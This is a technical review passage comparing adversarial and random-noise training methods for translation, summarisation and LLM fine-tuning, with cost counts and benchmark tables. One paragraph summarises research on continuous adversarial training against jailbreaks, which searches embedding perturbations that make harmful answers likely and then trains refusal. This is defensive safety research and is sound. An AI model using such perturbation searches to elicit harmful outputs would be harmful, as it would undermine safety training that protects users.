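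The aim throughout was to improve quality on clean text, as Zuo and colleagues state. They give no scores for translating damaged text. Their one robustness test used Adversarial NLI, a set of inference questions that people wrote to fool models. Fine-tuned BERT models answered 46.8% of its development questions correctly with ordinary training, 47.8% with SMART and 49.3% with SALT.

### Comparing values of ε

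The published settings look inconsistent until one checks what each ε limits.

| Method | Task | What ε sets | ε | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sato and colleagues | Translation | Exact length of the sentence's perturbation, separately for encoder and decoder | 1 | 1 |
| SALT | Translation | Maximum length for the sentence | 0.1 to 0.3 | 1 |
| SALT | Fine-tuning BERT | Maximum length for the text | 1 | 2 |
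| FreeLB | Fine-tuning RoBERTa | Maximum length for the text | 0.15 to 0.6 | 2 to 3 |
| SMART | Fine-tuning BERT and RoBERTa | Maximum shift of a single entry | 0.00001 | 1 |

Sato and colleagues' formula always uses the full allowed length, so their perturbations were at least three to ten times as long as SALT's maximum. They report that VAT needed no heavy search for good settings. Zuo and colleagues, by contrast, write that most methods depend on careful tuning of ε and K, and that even then the perturbation is sometimes too strong.

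SALT's printed settings for German to English give the random start a standard deviation of 0.0001 per entry and use a step size of 0.0001. If the ascent step uses Adam, one of the two optimisers tried, it moves each entry by about 0.0001. For 25 tokens with 512 entries each, the resulting perturbation is about 0.016 long, so the limit of 0.3 would never apply to a sentence of ordinary length, and changing it would have no effect.

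Yet ε did affect the results. On the German-English data, SMART's BLEU fell steadily as ε grew from 0.01 to 0.5, while SALT's stayed about the same over a wide range. When they limited the size of each entry in the perturbation instead of its total length, SALT reached the same quality over a narrower range and SMART became unstable. The program therefore probably rescales the perturbation to length ε or takes larger steps than the paper lists. Anyone borrowing ε = 0.3 would need to know which.

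In the sweep, SMART did best at an ε of 0.01, the smallest value tested, so its optimum may be lower still, which would fit the tiny ε in the original paper. Zuo and colleagues list one set of translation settings and no separate ones for the baselines. If SMART's scores in the results table come from the same ε of 0.1 to 0.3 as SALT's, they are lower than SMART can achieve. Part of SALT's advantage would then be that it tolerates a poorly chosen ε, which is still useful to someone who can't run a sweep.

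The number of steps mattered less. SALT's BLEU hardly changed with K, and Zuo and colleagues recommend one or two.

### Why strong perturbations make a model underfit

Near the clean input, the KL loss grows with the square of ε, so raising ε from 0.01 to 0.5 multiplies the loss by about 2,500, as long as that approximation holds. The loss on clean sentences stays the same size, so the perturbed term dominates the objective.

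The model can reduce the KL loss by becoming smoother around each sentence, as intended, but also by relying less on the source text. A model that gave the same output probabilities for every source sentence would have a KL loss of zero but could not translate. Long before that extreme, the model fits the reference translations less well in exchange for outputs that change less under perturbation. This underfitting shows up as a higher loss on the clean training data. Lowering λ offsets some of the effect, so it makes sense to tune λ and the perturbation strength together.

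A large enough ε also makes the task contradictory. Two unrelated embeddings of length 1 are about 1.41 apart, so a shift of 0.71 can move each word to the point halfway between them. At that point, the gold-label loss favours one translation for sentences that contained the first word and another for sentences that contained the second, so the best the model can do is give each a probability of one half. This is a worst case, because a gradient step rarely points straight at another word, but an ε of 1 on embeddings of that length allows it.

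The direct evidence comes from classifiers and similar models. Zuo and colleagues plotted the losses on a sentiment test and a sentence-similarity test, and SALT had a lower loss than SMART on both the training and the validation data. If overfitting were SMART's only problem, SALT would not have lowered both losses. Zhu and colleagues measured the loss on clean CoLA examples that all their models classified correctly. The median was 0.0005 with ordinary training, 0.0007 with FreeLB and 0.0436 with plain projected ascent. The model trained with plain projected ascent was far less certain of its correct answers, but it still scored slightly higher on the whole test than the ordinary model (70.84 against 69.91). A higher clean loss is therefore a warning sign, but only the score on held-out text can show whether ε is too large. If the loss explodes instead of settling at a higher level, training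 is diverging, which is a different problem.

These results support starting a translation model with one ascent step and a small ε, and raising ε only while BLEU on clean validation text improves. Someone who wants robustness also needs a validation set of altered text, because the best ε for altered text may differ from the best ε for clean text.

### The same search in large language models

Developers of large language models now use this inner loop against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, perturb the embeddings of a harmful request in ten ascent steps, limiting each token's shift to 5% to 10% of the average embedding length. They search for the shift that makes a given harmful answer most likely, then train the model to refuse anyway.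 This took at least 299 times fewer forward and backward passes than training on attacks made of real tokens, and a one-step version was about as robust but slightly less capable. *MixAT* (2025) combines embedding perturbations with attacks in real text, since models trained on only one kind generalised less well. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, leave the search unchanged and give more weight to the examples with the highest loss, which in one comparison cut the average success rate of attacks on Mistral-7B from 44% to 21%. Xhonneux and colleagues found the same trade-off over ε, with larger values making models more robust and less capable. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, proved for a simplified transformer that an upper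 bound on its error under attack falls as ε grows, but the bound doesn't cover quality on ordinary requests. In their tests with ε = 0.05, the success rate of a standard attack on Mistral-7B fell from 74.6% to 7.4%, while the model's win rate against a reference model on ordinary instructions fell from 91% to 16%.

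## Weighing the extra training time against cheaper perturbations

Every gradient-based perturbation requires at least one extra run of the network per batch, while a random change to the input adds almost no computation. A fair test of adversarial training therefore compares it with random noise, longer training or a second model, giving each the same total computing time.

### Counting the passes

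An ordinary training update takes one forward and one backward pass, and the backward pass typically takes about twice as long. The table gives the number of passes through the translation model that each method needs per update.

| Training | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 |
| Random change to the input | 1 | 1 |
| One-step perturbation computed from the reference | 2 | 2 |
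| VAT with a random start and one round | 3 | 3 |
| K ascent steps, then training on the result | K + 1 | K + 1 |
| FreeLB | K | K |
| AdvGen | 3 | 3 |

The one-step method needs only two because it reuses the clean backward pass. *Prediction Difference Regularization against Perturbation for Neural Machine Translation* (Guo, Ma and colleagues, 2022) gives the same count. The row for K ascent steps applies when the search starts from the clean embeddings. A random start adds one pass of each kind because the first ascent step cannot share a pass with the clean loss.

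AdvGen runs the translation model three times, first on the clean pair, then on the altered source with the original decoder input (to get the gradient for the decoder's words), and finally on the pair with both sides altered. It also runs two language models, each made of two six-layer networks, one for each reading direction. Together the language models have 24 layers, twice as many as the base Transformer, and because they keep training, every update includes a forward and a backward pass through them. By this rough count, an AdvGen update takes about five times as much computation as an ordinary one.

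A small second network can also generate the perturbations. In *Generative Adversarial Training Can Improve Neural Language Models* (2022), a single-layer recurrent network outputs one for each word. Every batch updates the language model to lower the loss and the small network to raise it. This added only about 20% to the training time, though the resulting perturbations may be less harmful than those computed from the gradient.

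### Measured speed and the price of a run

Takase and Kiyono measured speed in tokens processed per second, relative to an ordinary base Transformer at 1.00. With adversarial perturbations, the base model ran at 0.44, so training took 2.3 times as long. The big model ran at 0.60 without perturbations and 0.20 with them, so its training took three times as long.

Both factors are higher than 2, the value expected from the number of passes. The KL loss may be one cause. If its gradient also flows through the clean output, training has to backpropagate through the clean pass twice, once to find the perturbation and once to update the parameters. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward one, each update then takes 2.7 times as long as an ordinary one.

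In 2021, Takase and Kiyono estimated that one adversarial run of the big model on 4.5 million English-German pairs cost about 1,800 US dollars, assuming on-demand rental of Amazon cloud machines with eight V100 graphics processors. At the measured speeds, an ordinary run would have cost about 600 dollars, so tuning ε or λ would cost an extra 1,200 dollars per setting. Prices will have changed since, but the ratio between the methods' costs depends less on the hardware. A run can also fail, as theirs did on summarisation data.

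Published statements about AdvGen's speed seem to conflict. Cheng and colleagues report that the AdvGen function's overhead is at most 20% of the standard Transformer's time, whereas Takase and Kiyono describe the method as slower than embedding perturbation because it runs language models. The two statements probably cover different parts of the method. In Cheng and colleagues' pseudocode, the function receives the candidate words' probabilities as an input, so the language models run outside it, and the 20% may cover little more than picking the replacement words. It can hardly cover the whole method, because training on the altered pair requires another full forward and backward pass. Takase and Kiyono did not time AdvGen, but judged its speed from its design.

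### Four cheaper changes to the input

Takase and Kiyono compared adversarial perturbation with four simpler methods. Each simpler method alters the input sentence and trains the model to produce the same reference output. The altered sentence replaces the clean one, so there is no second loss to compute.

Word dropout replaces randomly chosen embeddings with the zero vector. Takase and Kiyono did this to each token with a probability of 10%.

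Random replacement swaps randomly chosen tokens for sampled ones. The uniform version samples every word in the vocabulary with equal probability. The similarity version samples a word $w$ with probability proportional to $e^{e(w) \cdot e(x_i)}$, which favours words whose embeddings resemble that of the original token $x_i$. The strength of this preference depends on the length of the embeddings. In a vocabulary of 30,000 words with embeddings of length 1, the original word is the most likely candidate, but its probability is only about 1 in 11,000, so the sampling is practically uniform. At length 4, its probability is more than 99%, so the sentence hardly changes.

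Scheduled sampling applies only to the decoder, replacing some of its input tokens with the model's own predictions. The original version decoded token by token. Takase and Kiyono used a faster version that predicts all positions at once from the reference and samples from those predictions, so it needs one extra decoder pass.

For all the replacement methods, the share of tokens that stay as they are falls during training:

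$$\alpha_t = \max\left(q, \frac{k}{k + e^{t/k}}\right),$$

where t is the number of updates so far, q = 0.9 and k = 1,000. The share starts just below 1 and reaches 0.9 after about 4,700 updates. Their English-German runs lasted 50,000 updates, so for nine tenths of the training the program selected 10% of the tokens for replacement.

### Clean quality after the same number of updates

The table below gives BLEU averaged over seven English-German news test sets. The first two score columns are for models trained on 4.5 million human-translated sentence pairs. For the last column, Takase and Kiyono added 20 million back-translated pairs and used a larger model. Speeds are for the larger model, relative to the ordinary base model. The adversarial runs used the KL loss, perturbed both the source and target sides, and kept Sato and colleagues' settings.

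| Training | Speed | Base model | Big model | 20 million pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.60 | 26.59 | 26.88 | 29.02 |
| Uniform replacement | 0.60 | 26.61 | 27.57 | 29.73 |
| Similarity replacement | 0.55 | 26.66 | 27.37 | 29.43 |
| Word dropout | 0.60 | 26.67 | 27.52 | 29.78 |
| Uniform replacement and word dropout | 0.60 | – | 27.51 | 29.66 |
| Similarity replacement and word dropout | 0.55 | – | 27.57 | 29.72 |
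| Scheduled sampling | 0.52 | 26.54 | 26.99 | 29.19 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.20 | 26.72 | 27.34 | 29.43 |

With the base model, all the methods scored within 0.18 points of each other, a difference that changing the random seed could easily produce. With the big model, adversarial perturbation gained 0.46 points over ordinary training, but uniform replacement gained 0.69 at three times the speed. With the added pairs, the gains were 0.41 and 0.71 respectively.

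Takase and Kiyono tried each simple method on the encoder, the decoder and both. For the base model, they chose the best placement by these same test scores, which slightly favours the simple methods, though adversarial perturbation still came first. For the big model, every simple method did best when applied to both sides. Sato and colleagues recommend the same placement for adversarial perturbation, so the choice gave the simple methods no advantage.

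### The same training time instead of the same number of updates

Adversarial perturbation did best on the smallest dataset, which had 160,000 German-English pairs. On this dataset, Takase and Kiyono averaged three runs per method and also trained some of the simple methods for twice as many updates.

| Training | Usual number of updates | Twice as many |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.22 | – |
| Uniform replacement | 35.53 | 35.81 |
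| Similarity replacement | 35.49 | 35.96 |
| Word dropout | 35.64 | 36.06 |
| Uniform replacement and word dropout | – | 36.20 |
| Similarity replacement and word dropout | – | 36.22 |
| Scheduled sampling | 35.49 | – |
| Adversarial perturbation | 36.09 | – |

After the same number of updates, adversarial perturbation leads the best simple method by 0.45 points, but each of its updates takes more than twice as long. In the same training time, word dropout can make twice as many updates and reaches 36.06, practically the same score as adversarial perturbation. Similarity replacement with word dropout reaches 36.22. Its lead of 0.13 over adversarial perturbation is too small to show that the combination is better, but it does show that longer training with random changes can match the gradient search.

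Comparing methods at equal training time is fairer for anyone with a fixed budget, because methods that make training harder also slow convergence. Stopping them all after the same number of updates can cut off a method that needs little compute per update while it is still improving. The table has no results for ordinary or adversarial models trained for twice as long, so it doesn't show how much either would have gained from more time.

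Adversarial perturbation suits small datasets best. A model with few training pairs overfits, so a regulariser has more to correct. Ordinary training also gains less from extra time, because it would only repeat the same sentences, so little is lost by using that time to search for perturbations. With millions of pairs, the same time could go into a larger model or more data. The gains over ordinary training fit this pattern only roughly. The gain was 0.87 points on 160,000 pairs, but on 4.5 million pairs it was 0.13 for the base model and 0.46 for the big one, which has more capacity to overfit.

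### An exact formula for the output embeddings

Wang and colleagues avoid the extra pass by using their exact formula for the output embeddings, which lowers the correct word's score by ε‖h‖, where h is the model's internal state. If three words have scores of 3, 2 and 1, and the first is correct, its probability is 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. When ε‖h‖ is 1, the correct word's score drops to 2, its probability falls to 0.42, and the loss rises to 0.86. To reduce the loss again, the model has to score the correct word well above the others.

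On translation, this raised BLEU as follows:

| Task and model | Ordinary | With perturbed output embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| English to German, base | 27.30 | 28.43 |
| English to German, big | 28.40 | 29.52 |
| German to English, small | 32.47 | 33.61 |
| German to English, base | 34.43 | 35.18 |

These gains are as large as those of much slower methods, but the perturbation is tiny. Wang and colleagues set ε to 0.005 times the length of the word's embedding. If a word has a score of 10 and its embedding has a cosine of 0.5 with h, the perturbation lowers that score by only 0.1. In their language-modelling tests, multipliers from 0.001 to 0.01 worked about equally well, and 0.05 made the model underfit. They also added Gaussian noise to the input embeddings and reduced it from 0.2 to zero during training, so the output perturbation may not account for the whole gain. The two ordinary English-German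 scores match those published for the original Transformer, and a difference in training code could explain part of the gap.

### Two dropout patterns instead of a search

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *R-Drop*, get their perturbation from dropout. They put each sentence pair into the batch twice. Dropout switches off different parts of the network for the two copies, so the model gives two slightly different sets of output probabilities, P₁ and P₂. The loss is

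$$-\log P_1(y \mid x) - \log P_2(y \mid x) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\left[\mathrm{KL}(P_1 \,\|\, P_2) + \mathrm{KL}(P_2 \,\|\, P_1)\right],$$

with α = 5 for translation. This is close to virtual adversarial training with a random change to the network in place of a harmful change to the embeddings.

R-Drop needs as many passes as the one-step method, since each sentence still goes through the model twice, but both copies fit in one batch. A step took about 10 milliseconds, compared with 9 for an ordinary batch twice the size, so the KL term itself added little time.

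On German to English, BLEU rose from 34.64 to 37.25. Doubling the batch gave only 34.93, whether with different sentences or with copies and no KL term, so nearly all the gain came from making the two outputs agree. The average over eight small translation tasks rose from 32.44 to 34.68. With millions of training pairs, English to German rose from 29.12 to 30.91 and English to French from 42.69 to 43.95. Fine-tuning the pre-trained model BART for news summarisation brought a smaller gain, from 44.16 to 44.51 on ROUGE-1.

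Liang and colleagues also compared German-English models after the same training time. They halved the number of different sentences in R-Drop's batches to keep the computation per step equal.

| Minutes of training | Ordinary | R-Drop |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27.14 | 16.06 |
| 30 | 33.62 | 31.56 |
| 60 | 34.18 | 33.61 |
| 90 | 34.54 | 34.91 |
| 150 | – | 35.74 |
| 200 | – | 36.13 |
| 300 | – | 36.39 |

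R-Drop was behind for the first hour and ahead after 90 minutes. Someone with only an hour to train would do better without it.

BLEU was 36.05 when the KL term had a weight of α = 1, 37.25 with α = 5 and 36.95 with α = 10. Sato and colleagues, and later Takase and Kiyono, kept the weight of the adversarial loss at 1. A higher weight might have improved their adversarial results too, although the two weights are not directly comparable.

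Extra training time can also go into a second ordinary model. When Liang and colleagues averaged the predictions of ordinary German-English models trained with different random seeds, one model scored 34.78, two scored 36.06 and three scored 36.37. Training two models takes about as long as training one adversarial model. The gain of 1.28 points from the second model is larger than the 0.87 that Takase and Kiyono measured for adversarial perturbation on a dataset of the same kind. However, both models must run for every translation.

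### An independent comparison

Guo and colleagues reran the main methods with a base Transformer on three datasets of different sizes. The English-German figures are averages over five test sets.

| Training | English to Romanian (0.6 million pairs) | English to German (4.5 million) | Chinese to English (20 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.16 | 32.09 | 23.98 |
| Word dropout | 34.13 | 32.77 | 24.20 |
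| Uniform replacement | 33.75 | 32.53 | 24.14 |
| Scheduled sampling | 33.62 | 32.63 | 23.74 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 33.65 | 32.70 | 24.17 |
| R-Drop | 34.14 | 33.16 | 25.08 |
| Word dropout with a penalty on changed outputs | 34.93 | 33.59 | 24.86 |

Word dropout beat adversarial perturbation on all three datasets, though by only 0.07 and 0.03 points on the two larger ones. Because every method trained for the same number of epochs or updates, the adversarial runs also had roughly twice as much computing time. The comparison may still slightly understate the adversarial method's performance, since Guo and colleagues describe a version that trains on the reference, and Sato and colleagues had got better results with the KL loss.

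R-Drop still gained about one point on each dataset. That is less than the 1.79 points Liang and colleagues reported from English to German, but they used the big model and a different test set. On 20 million pairs, R-Drop was the only one of the five existing methods that helped much.

The last row is Guo and colleagues' own method, which combines word dropout with a penalty on the difference between the outputs for the clean and altered input. They designed it after finding that dropping or replacing 5% of the words made the correct output more probable for up to 30% to 40% of the tokens. They took this as a sign that the model had not yet fitted the clean sentence well. English-German BLEU was 33.73 when they trained on altered input only for the tokens that had become less probable, compared with 33.20 for ordinary word dropout and 32.55 for ordinary training. It was 30.16 when they did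 so only for the tokens that had become more probable.

### Random noise in fine-tuning chat models

Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, applied random embedding noise to the fine-tuning of large language models. For a text of L tokens with d numbers per embedding, they draw each noise entry uniformly between −1 and 1 and multiply it by $\alpha/\sqrt{Ld}$. The norm of the noise is therefore about $\alpha/\sqrt{3}$, or 2.9 for α = 5, whatever the length of the text. FreeLB uses the same scaling for its random start, but NEFTune trains directly on the noisy embeddings, so it needs only one forward and one backward pass.

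GPT-4 compared the fine-tuned models' answers with those of Text-Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and chose the better one. LLaMA-2-7B won 29.79% of the comparisons when fine-tuned on the Alpaca instruction set without noise, and 64.69% when fine-tuned with it. Averaged over four training sets, the win rate rose from 57.71% to 72.80%. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same.

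The NEFTune paper also tests FreeLB, in one of the few direct comparisons of random and adversarial perturbation in a generative model. With ChatGPT as the judge, LLaMA-1-7B had a win rate of 62.30% without noise, 63.48% with FreeLB after tuning and 67.45% with NEFTune. FreeLB's gradient search gained about a quarter as much as random noise and took more computation.

Part of NEFTune's gain probably comes from longer answers, which judges tend to prefer. With NEFTune, the average length of the Alpaca model's answers rose from 375 to 1,062 characters. In a test with LLaMA-1, asking the ordinary model for a long and comprehensive answer raised its win rate from 32.36% to 48.01%, but NEFTune reached 61.99%, so length doesn't explain the whole gain. The gains were much smaller when Jain and colleagues trained only small adapter matrices on a compressed model, for example from 26.71% to at most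 31.43%.

It's doubtful whether the chat results carry over to translation. NEFTune seems to work by making the model less tied to the exact wording of its training answers. On training prompts, its answers overlapped less with the references, as measured by BLEU and ROUGE. This looser fit is useful in a chat model, which should not copy the style of a small dataset, but the content of a translation is much more constrained.

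### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies mostly apply these methods to new tasks instead of rerunning the original comparisons. *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026) repeats the 2023 win rates as its reason for using noise, then fine-tunes a model to find names, dates and amounts in 1,693 financial sentences. It describes the noise as uniform with magnitude 0.1. Anyone reusing this setting would need to know whether 0.1 is the largest value of each entry or NEFTune's α. For 25 tokens with 4,096 numbers each, the noise vector's length would be about 18.5 in the first case and 0.06 in the second.

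*Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) adds noise inside selected layers instead of at the embeddings. Mistral-7B scored 45.84 on a set of hard reasoning tasks with noise in three layers and 44.34 without noise, but some settings did no better than the model without noise. The best of several settings will look good partly by chance, so this is weak support for the general idea.

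The review *Direct Speech to Speech Translation* (2025) describes a speech system that also used R-Drop to stabilise training. This example shows that developers find R-Drop practical beyond text, but it adds no new measurement of the method's effect.

The most systematic recent evidence comes from *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization* (2026), which studies a different kind of random change called BPE dropout. This method randomly skips some of the steps that join characters into tokens, so the same word can split differently each time the model reads it. In tests on German, English, Spanish and French, models pre-trained in the ordinary way scored about 0.7 to 1.8 points higher in ten of eleven settings when fine-tuned with BPE dropout, and 0.1 lower in the other. The tests used language-understanding tasks with limited training data, where regularisation is most likely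 to help.

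## Using the method for summarisation

Most of the results so far come from translation, where the output has to account for almost every word of the input. A summary leaves most of the input out. *Reexamining zero-shot summarization* (Bhatnagar, Bindal and colleagues, 2026) reports that articles in CNN/DailyMail, a standard collection of news articles with reference summaries, average 692 words, while the summaries average 52. Changing one word of such an article usually doesn't change the correct summary, but it can change it substantially if the summary depends on that word.

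Most random replacements in a long article are wasted because they fall on words the summary doesn't use. Replacements that fall on important words can make the reference wrong, as they can in translation. If "earthquake" becomes "fire" in a news sentence and the reference headline still reports an earthquake, the model learns to write things the source doesn't contain.

Small changes that preserve the input's meaning can also cause errors. Chen, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Robustness of Summarization Systems with Dual Augmentation*, misspelled "conference" as "confecence" in a sentence about European and Mediterranean ministers. A fine-tuned BART model had correctly summarised the original sentence as describing a first-ever conference on cooperation. With the typo, its summary had the ministers meeting in Greece, although Greece does not appear in the sentence.

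### Forcing a different headline

Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Seq2Sick*, looked for the smallest change that would make a summariser write something else. (Minhao Cheng, the first author, is not the Yong Cheng of AdvGen.) Their model was an LSTM that turns one news sentence into a headline. The search shifts the word embeddings by δ to minimise

$$L(e(x) + \delta) + \lambda_1 \sum_i \|\delta_i\| + \lambda_2 \sum_i \min_{w} \|e(x_i) + \delta_i - e(w)\|,$$

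where L is low when the attack succeeds. The second term adds up the lengths of the shifts without squaring them, which pushes most of them to exactly zero, so that few words change. The third keeps every shifted embedding close to some real word w. After each step the program also moves the result onto real words. This last part is essential. When they searched freely and converted the result to words only at the end, all 100 attempts to force a chosen keyword into the headline failed.

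On Gigaword, a large collection of news sentences paired with headlines, the attack changed 2.17 words per sentence, out of about 30, and in 86.0% of cases the new headline differed from the old one at every word position. It forced one chosen keyword into the headline in 99.8% of cases, two in 96.5% and three in 43.0%, but forcing in three required changing 8.86 words per sentence. Results were similar on two smaller test sets, DUC 2003 and DUC 2004.

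These rates overstate the weakness of the model. The position-by-position comparison is lenient, counting "a vision for the world" as entirely different from "asia 's leaders are a man of the world". Many of the altered inputs also no longer make sense. To get "police arrest" into a headline about food shortages in North Korea, the program wrote "detectives" and "apprehended" into the source, so the headline followed its input fairly well. Cheng and colleagues argue that the meaning survives because a sentiment classifier's label changed for only 2.2% of the sentences, but a sentence about famine stays negative even if the people in it change. The experiment mainly shows that a headline can depend on two or three words.

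### How SummAttacker chooses a word

SummAttacker, the attack of Chen and colleagues, tries to keep the meaning and change only the wording. It works on a BART summariser as follows:

1. The model processes the document and its summary. At each output position, the decoder's attention distributes weight over the source tokens. The program picks the source word that receives the highest weight at any position, unless it is the name of a person or place.
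2. BART also acts as the language model and proposes the ten likeliest words for that place. The program removes antonyms and very common words such as "the".
3. From the remaining words, the program takes the one that AdvGen's rule would choose, whose embedding lies most nearly in the direction that raises the loss.
4. It alters as many words as the attack budget allows, which is 1% of the tokens for Gigaword and 5% for CNN/DailyMail.

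The main difference from AdvGen is in step 1. AdvGen picks source positions at random, which is reasonable for translation but would mostly miss the words that matter to a summary.

In Gigaword, the budget is one word. Chen and colleagues give the average input as 70 words, but the sample in *Seq2Sick* averaged 30, so one word may be closer to 3% of the input than to 1%. In CNN/DailyMail, 5% of a 700-word article is about 35 words.

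Three doctoral students rated 100 original and 100 altered texts on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives their average scores and, for each dataset, the similarity between original and altered texts according to a sentence-encoding model, where 1 means identical.

| | Meaning, original | Meaning, altered | Grammar, original | Grammar, altered | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaword | 4.4 | 4.1 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 0.96 |
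| CNN/DailyMail | 4.4 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 0.94 |

The altered texts read almost as well as the originals. Since the originals also got a score for meaning, the raters seem to have judged whether each text made sense rather than whether the altered text kept the original's meaning. The similarity figure does compare the two, but swapping one word in a long passage barely changes it, even if the word is crucial. Some of the published examples change the meaning. In one, "wildfire" became "bonfire". In another, "government" became "party", and BART then had Obama asking voters to back the Republicans' policies.

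Chen and colleagues also examined 50 cases where summaries got worse, and found that the replacement words were on average four times rarer than the words they replaced. This suggests a simple remedy of showing the model rare words more often in training. Uniform random replacement also does this, since most words in a vocabulary are rare, but they didn't use it as a baseline.

### Training on attacked documents and mixed decoder states

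Their training method, DASum, adds two kinds of altered data, hence their term "dual augmentation". On the encoder side, the model is trained to produce the reference summary from documents that SummAttacker has altered. They appear to generate these documents once, before training, whereas min-max training computes a new perturbation at every update.

On the decoder side, the program builds a pseudo-word for each position from the model's own predictions:

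$$\hat y_t = \sum_{v} \frac{e^{l_t[v]/T}}{\sum_u e^{l_t[u]/T}} \, e(v),$$

where $l_t[v]$ is the score the decoder gives word v at position t. Suppose the decoder gives "ministers" a probability of 0.7 and "leaders" 0.3. With T = 1, the Gigaword setting, the pseudo-word is 70% of one embedding plus 30% of the other. With T = 0.1, the setting for CNN/DailyMail, the weight of "leaders" falls to about 0.0002, so the pseudo-word is practically the model's top prediction. The program runs the decoder on both the reference words and the pseudo-words, picks a decoder layer at random and mixes the hidden states there, 0.7 from the reference and 0.3 from the pseudo-words.

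This half of the method is closer to scheduled sampling than to min-max adversarial training, because it does not search for a perturbation that increases the loss. Like scheduled sampling, it feeds the decoder its own predictions, but it blends them with the reference instead of replacing reference words.

The total loss adds four parts with equal weight: the ordinary loss, the loss on attacked documents, the loss with mixed decoder states, and KL terms that keep the outputs for both kinds of altered data close to the output for the clean document. The printed formulas define the first three as log-probabilities without a minus sign, so anyone implementing them has to add it. Chen and colleagues also add natural human errors, such as misspellings, to the training documents at a rate of 30%.

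The table gives ROUGE-1, which counts single words, on test documents altered by SummAttacker. ProphetNet is another pre-trained model. SSTIA mixes pseudo-words into the decoder's input embeddings only, and R3F trains with random noise.

| Model | Gigaword, one word altered | CNN/DailyMail, 5% altered |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 35.23 | 36.45 |
| ProphetNet | 35.56 | 36.98 |
| R3F | 35.69 | 37.28 |
| SSTIA | 36.55 | 37.49 |
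| DASum | 38.15 | 42.17 |
| DASum without the loss on attacked documents | 36.71 | – |
| DASum without the KL terms | 37.21 | – |
| DASum without mixed decoder states | 37.36 | – |

DASum beats BART by 2.92 points on Gigaword and 5.72 on CNN/DailyMail. The loss on attacked documents contributes most. Without it, DASum scores 1.44 points lower on Gigaword and is about level with SSTIA. That version probably still trained on attacked documents, because one of the KL terms compares the outputs for the clean and the attacked document. Training on the attack could therefore contribute more than 1.44 points.

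### Trained and tested on the same attack

This result is weak because SummAttacker produced both the training and the test alterations. DASum had learned from thousands of documents with this kind of word swap, and the other four models had not. The typo test has the same problem. Chen and colleagues took its errors from Belinkov and Bisk's table of real misspellings, and they had also put natural errors into the training documents, quite possibly from the same table. It is therefore unsurprising that DASum lost the least as the share of misspelled words rose.

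In translation, models trained on damaged text improved mainly on the kinds of damage they had seen, so a test on unseen damage, such as paraphrased or reordered sentences, would be more informative. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they cover only changes to words, and that robustness to changes in whole sentences is a separate problem. A fairer baseline would also help, such as BART fine-tuned on documents with the same number of randomly chosen synonyms and typos. In the translation experiments of Tan and colleagues, random replacement of this kind accounted for two thirds of the improvement.

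It is also unclear whether they attacked each model separately. If they altered the test documents once to fool BART and gave those versions to every model, DASum faced an attack aimed at another model, which is easier to resist.

Chen and colleagues report that R3F's average ROUGE on CNN/DailyMail dropped by 7.33 points under attack. They seem to have taken the clean scores from the paper that introduced R3F, because the difference between those scores and their own attacked scores is exactly 7.33. Part of the drop could then come from differences between the two training set-ups. DASum's quality on clean text looks good but unremarkable. On Gigaword, they report that its ROUGE-2, which counts word pairs, dropped by 2.22 to 18.53 under attack. This implies a clean score of 20.75, compared with a published 20.69 for R3F and 20.09 for BART.

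### R3F: random noise instead of a search

R3F comes from *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, which starts from SMART's smoothness term and removes the search for a harmful perturbation. The loss is

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \left[ \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x, z)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, z) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x)\big) \right],$$

where z is random noise on the embeddings, drawn from a normal or a uniform distribution. The aim is to stop fine-tuning from destroying general knowledge in the pre-trained model, the "representational collapse" of the title. For summarisation, λ was 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1.

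The paper counts two forward passes and one backward pass per update, equivalent to four forward passes, compared with three for ordinary training and six for SMART with one ascent step. The figure of four looks too low. If gradients flow through both outputs, as the symmetric formula suggests, the backward pass must go through the network twice, and the update takes twice as much computation as an ordinary one.

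ROUGE-1 on clean test data rose on all three datasets:

| Training | CNN/DailyMail | Gigaword | Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 44.16 | 39.29 | 24.19 |
| BART with R3F | 44.38 | 40.45 | 30.31 |

The gain is negligible on CNN/DailyMail but very large on Reddit posts. The paper reports no summarisation scores for SMART or FreeLB, so its claim to match the adversarial methods is based on classification results.

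It's hard to see how the noise itself could do this. Its standard deviation was 0.00001 per entry, so for 30 tokens with 1,024 entries each, the whole perturbation has a length of about 0.002. The KL term should therefore be almost zero, as with SMART's similarly tiny perturbation. Dropout, which was set to 0.1, is a more likely cause. If the two forward passes switch off different parts of the network, their outputs differ far more than the noise could make them, and R3F becomes very close to R-Drop with a small weight. R-Drop's gain in news summarisation was small too.

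Under SummAttacker's attack, R3F beat plain BART by 0.83 points on CNN/DailyMail and 0.46 on Gigaword. The Gigaword lead is smaller than R3F's published lead on clean text, so it is little evidence that R3F made the model more robust on that dataset.

### Contrastive learning with perturbed decoder states

*Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Conditional Text Generation* (Lee, Lee and Hwang, 2020) introduces CLAPS, which trains the model to tell the right answer from a harmfully perturbed version of it. Gold-label and virtual adversarial training instead teach the model to ignore such a perturbation. CLAPS is meant to make up for the weaknesses of teacher forcing.

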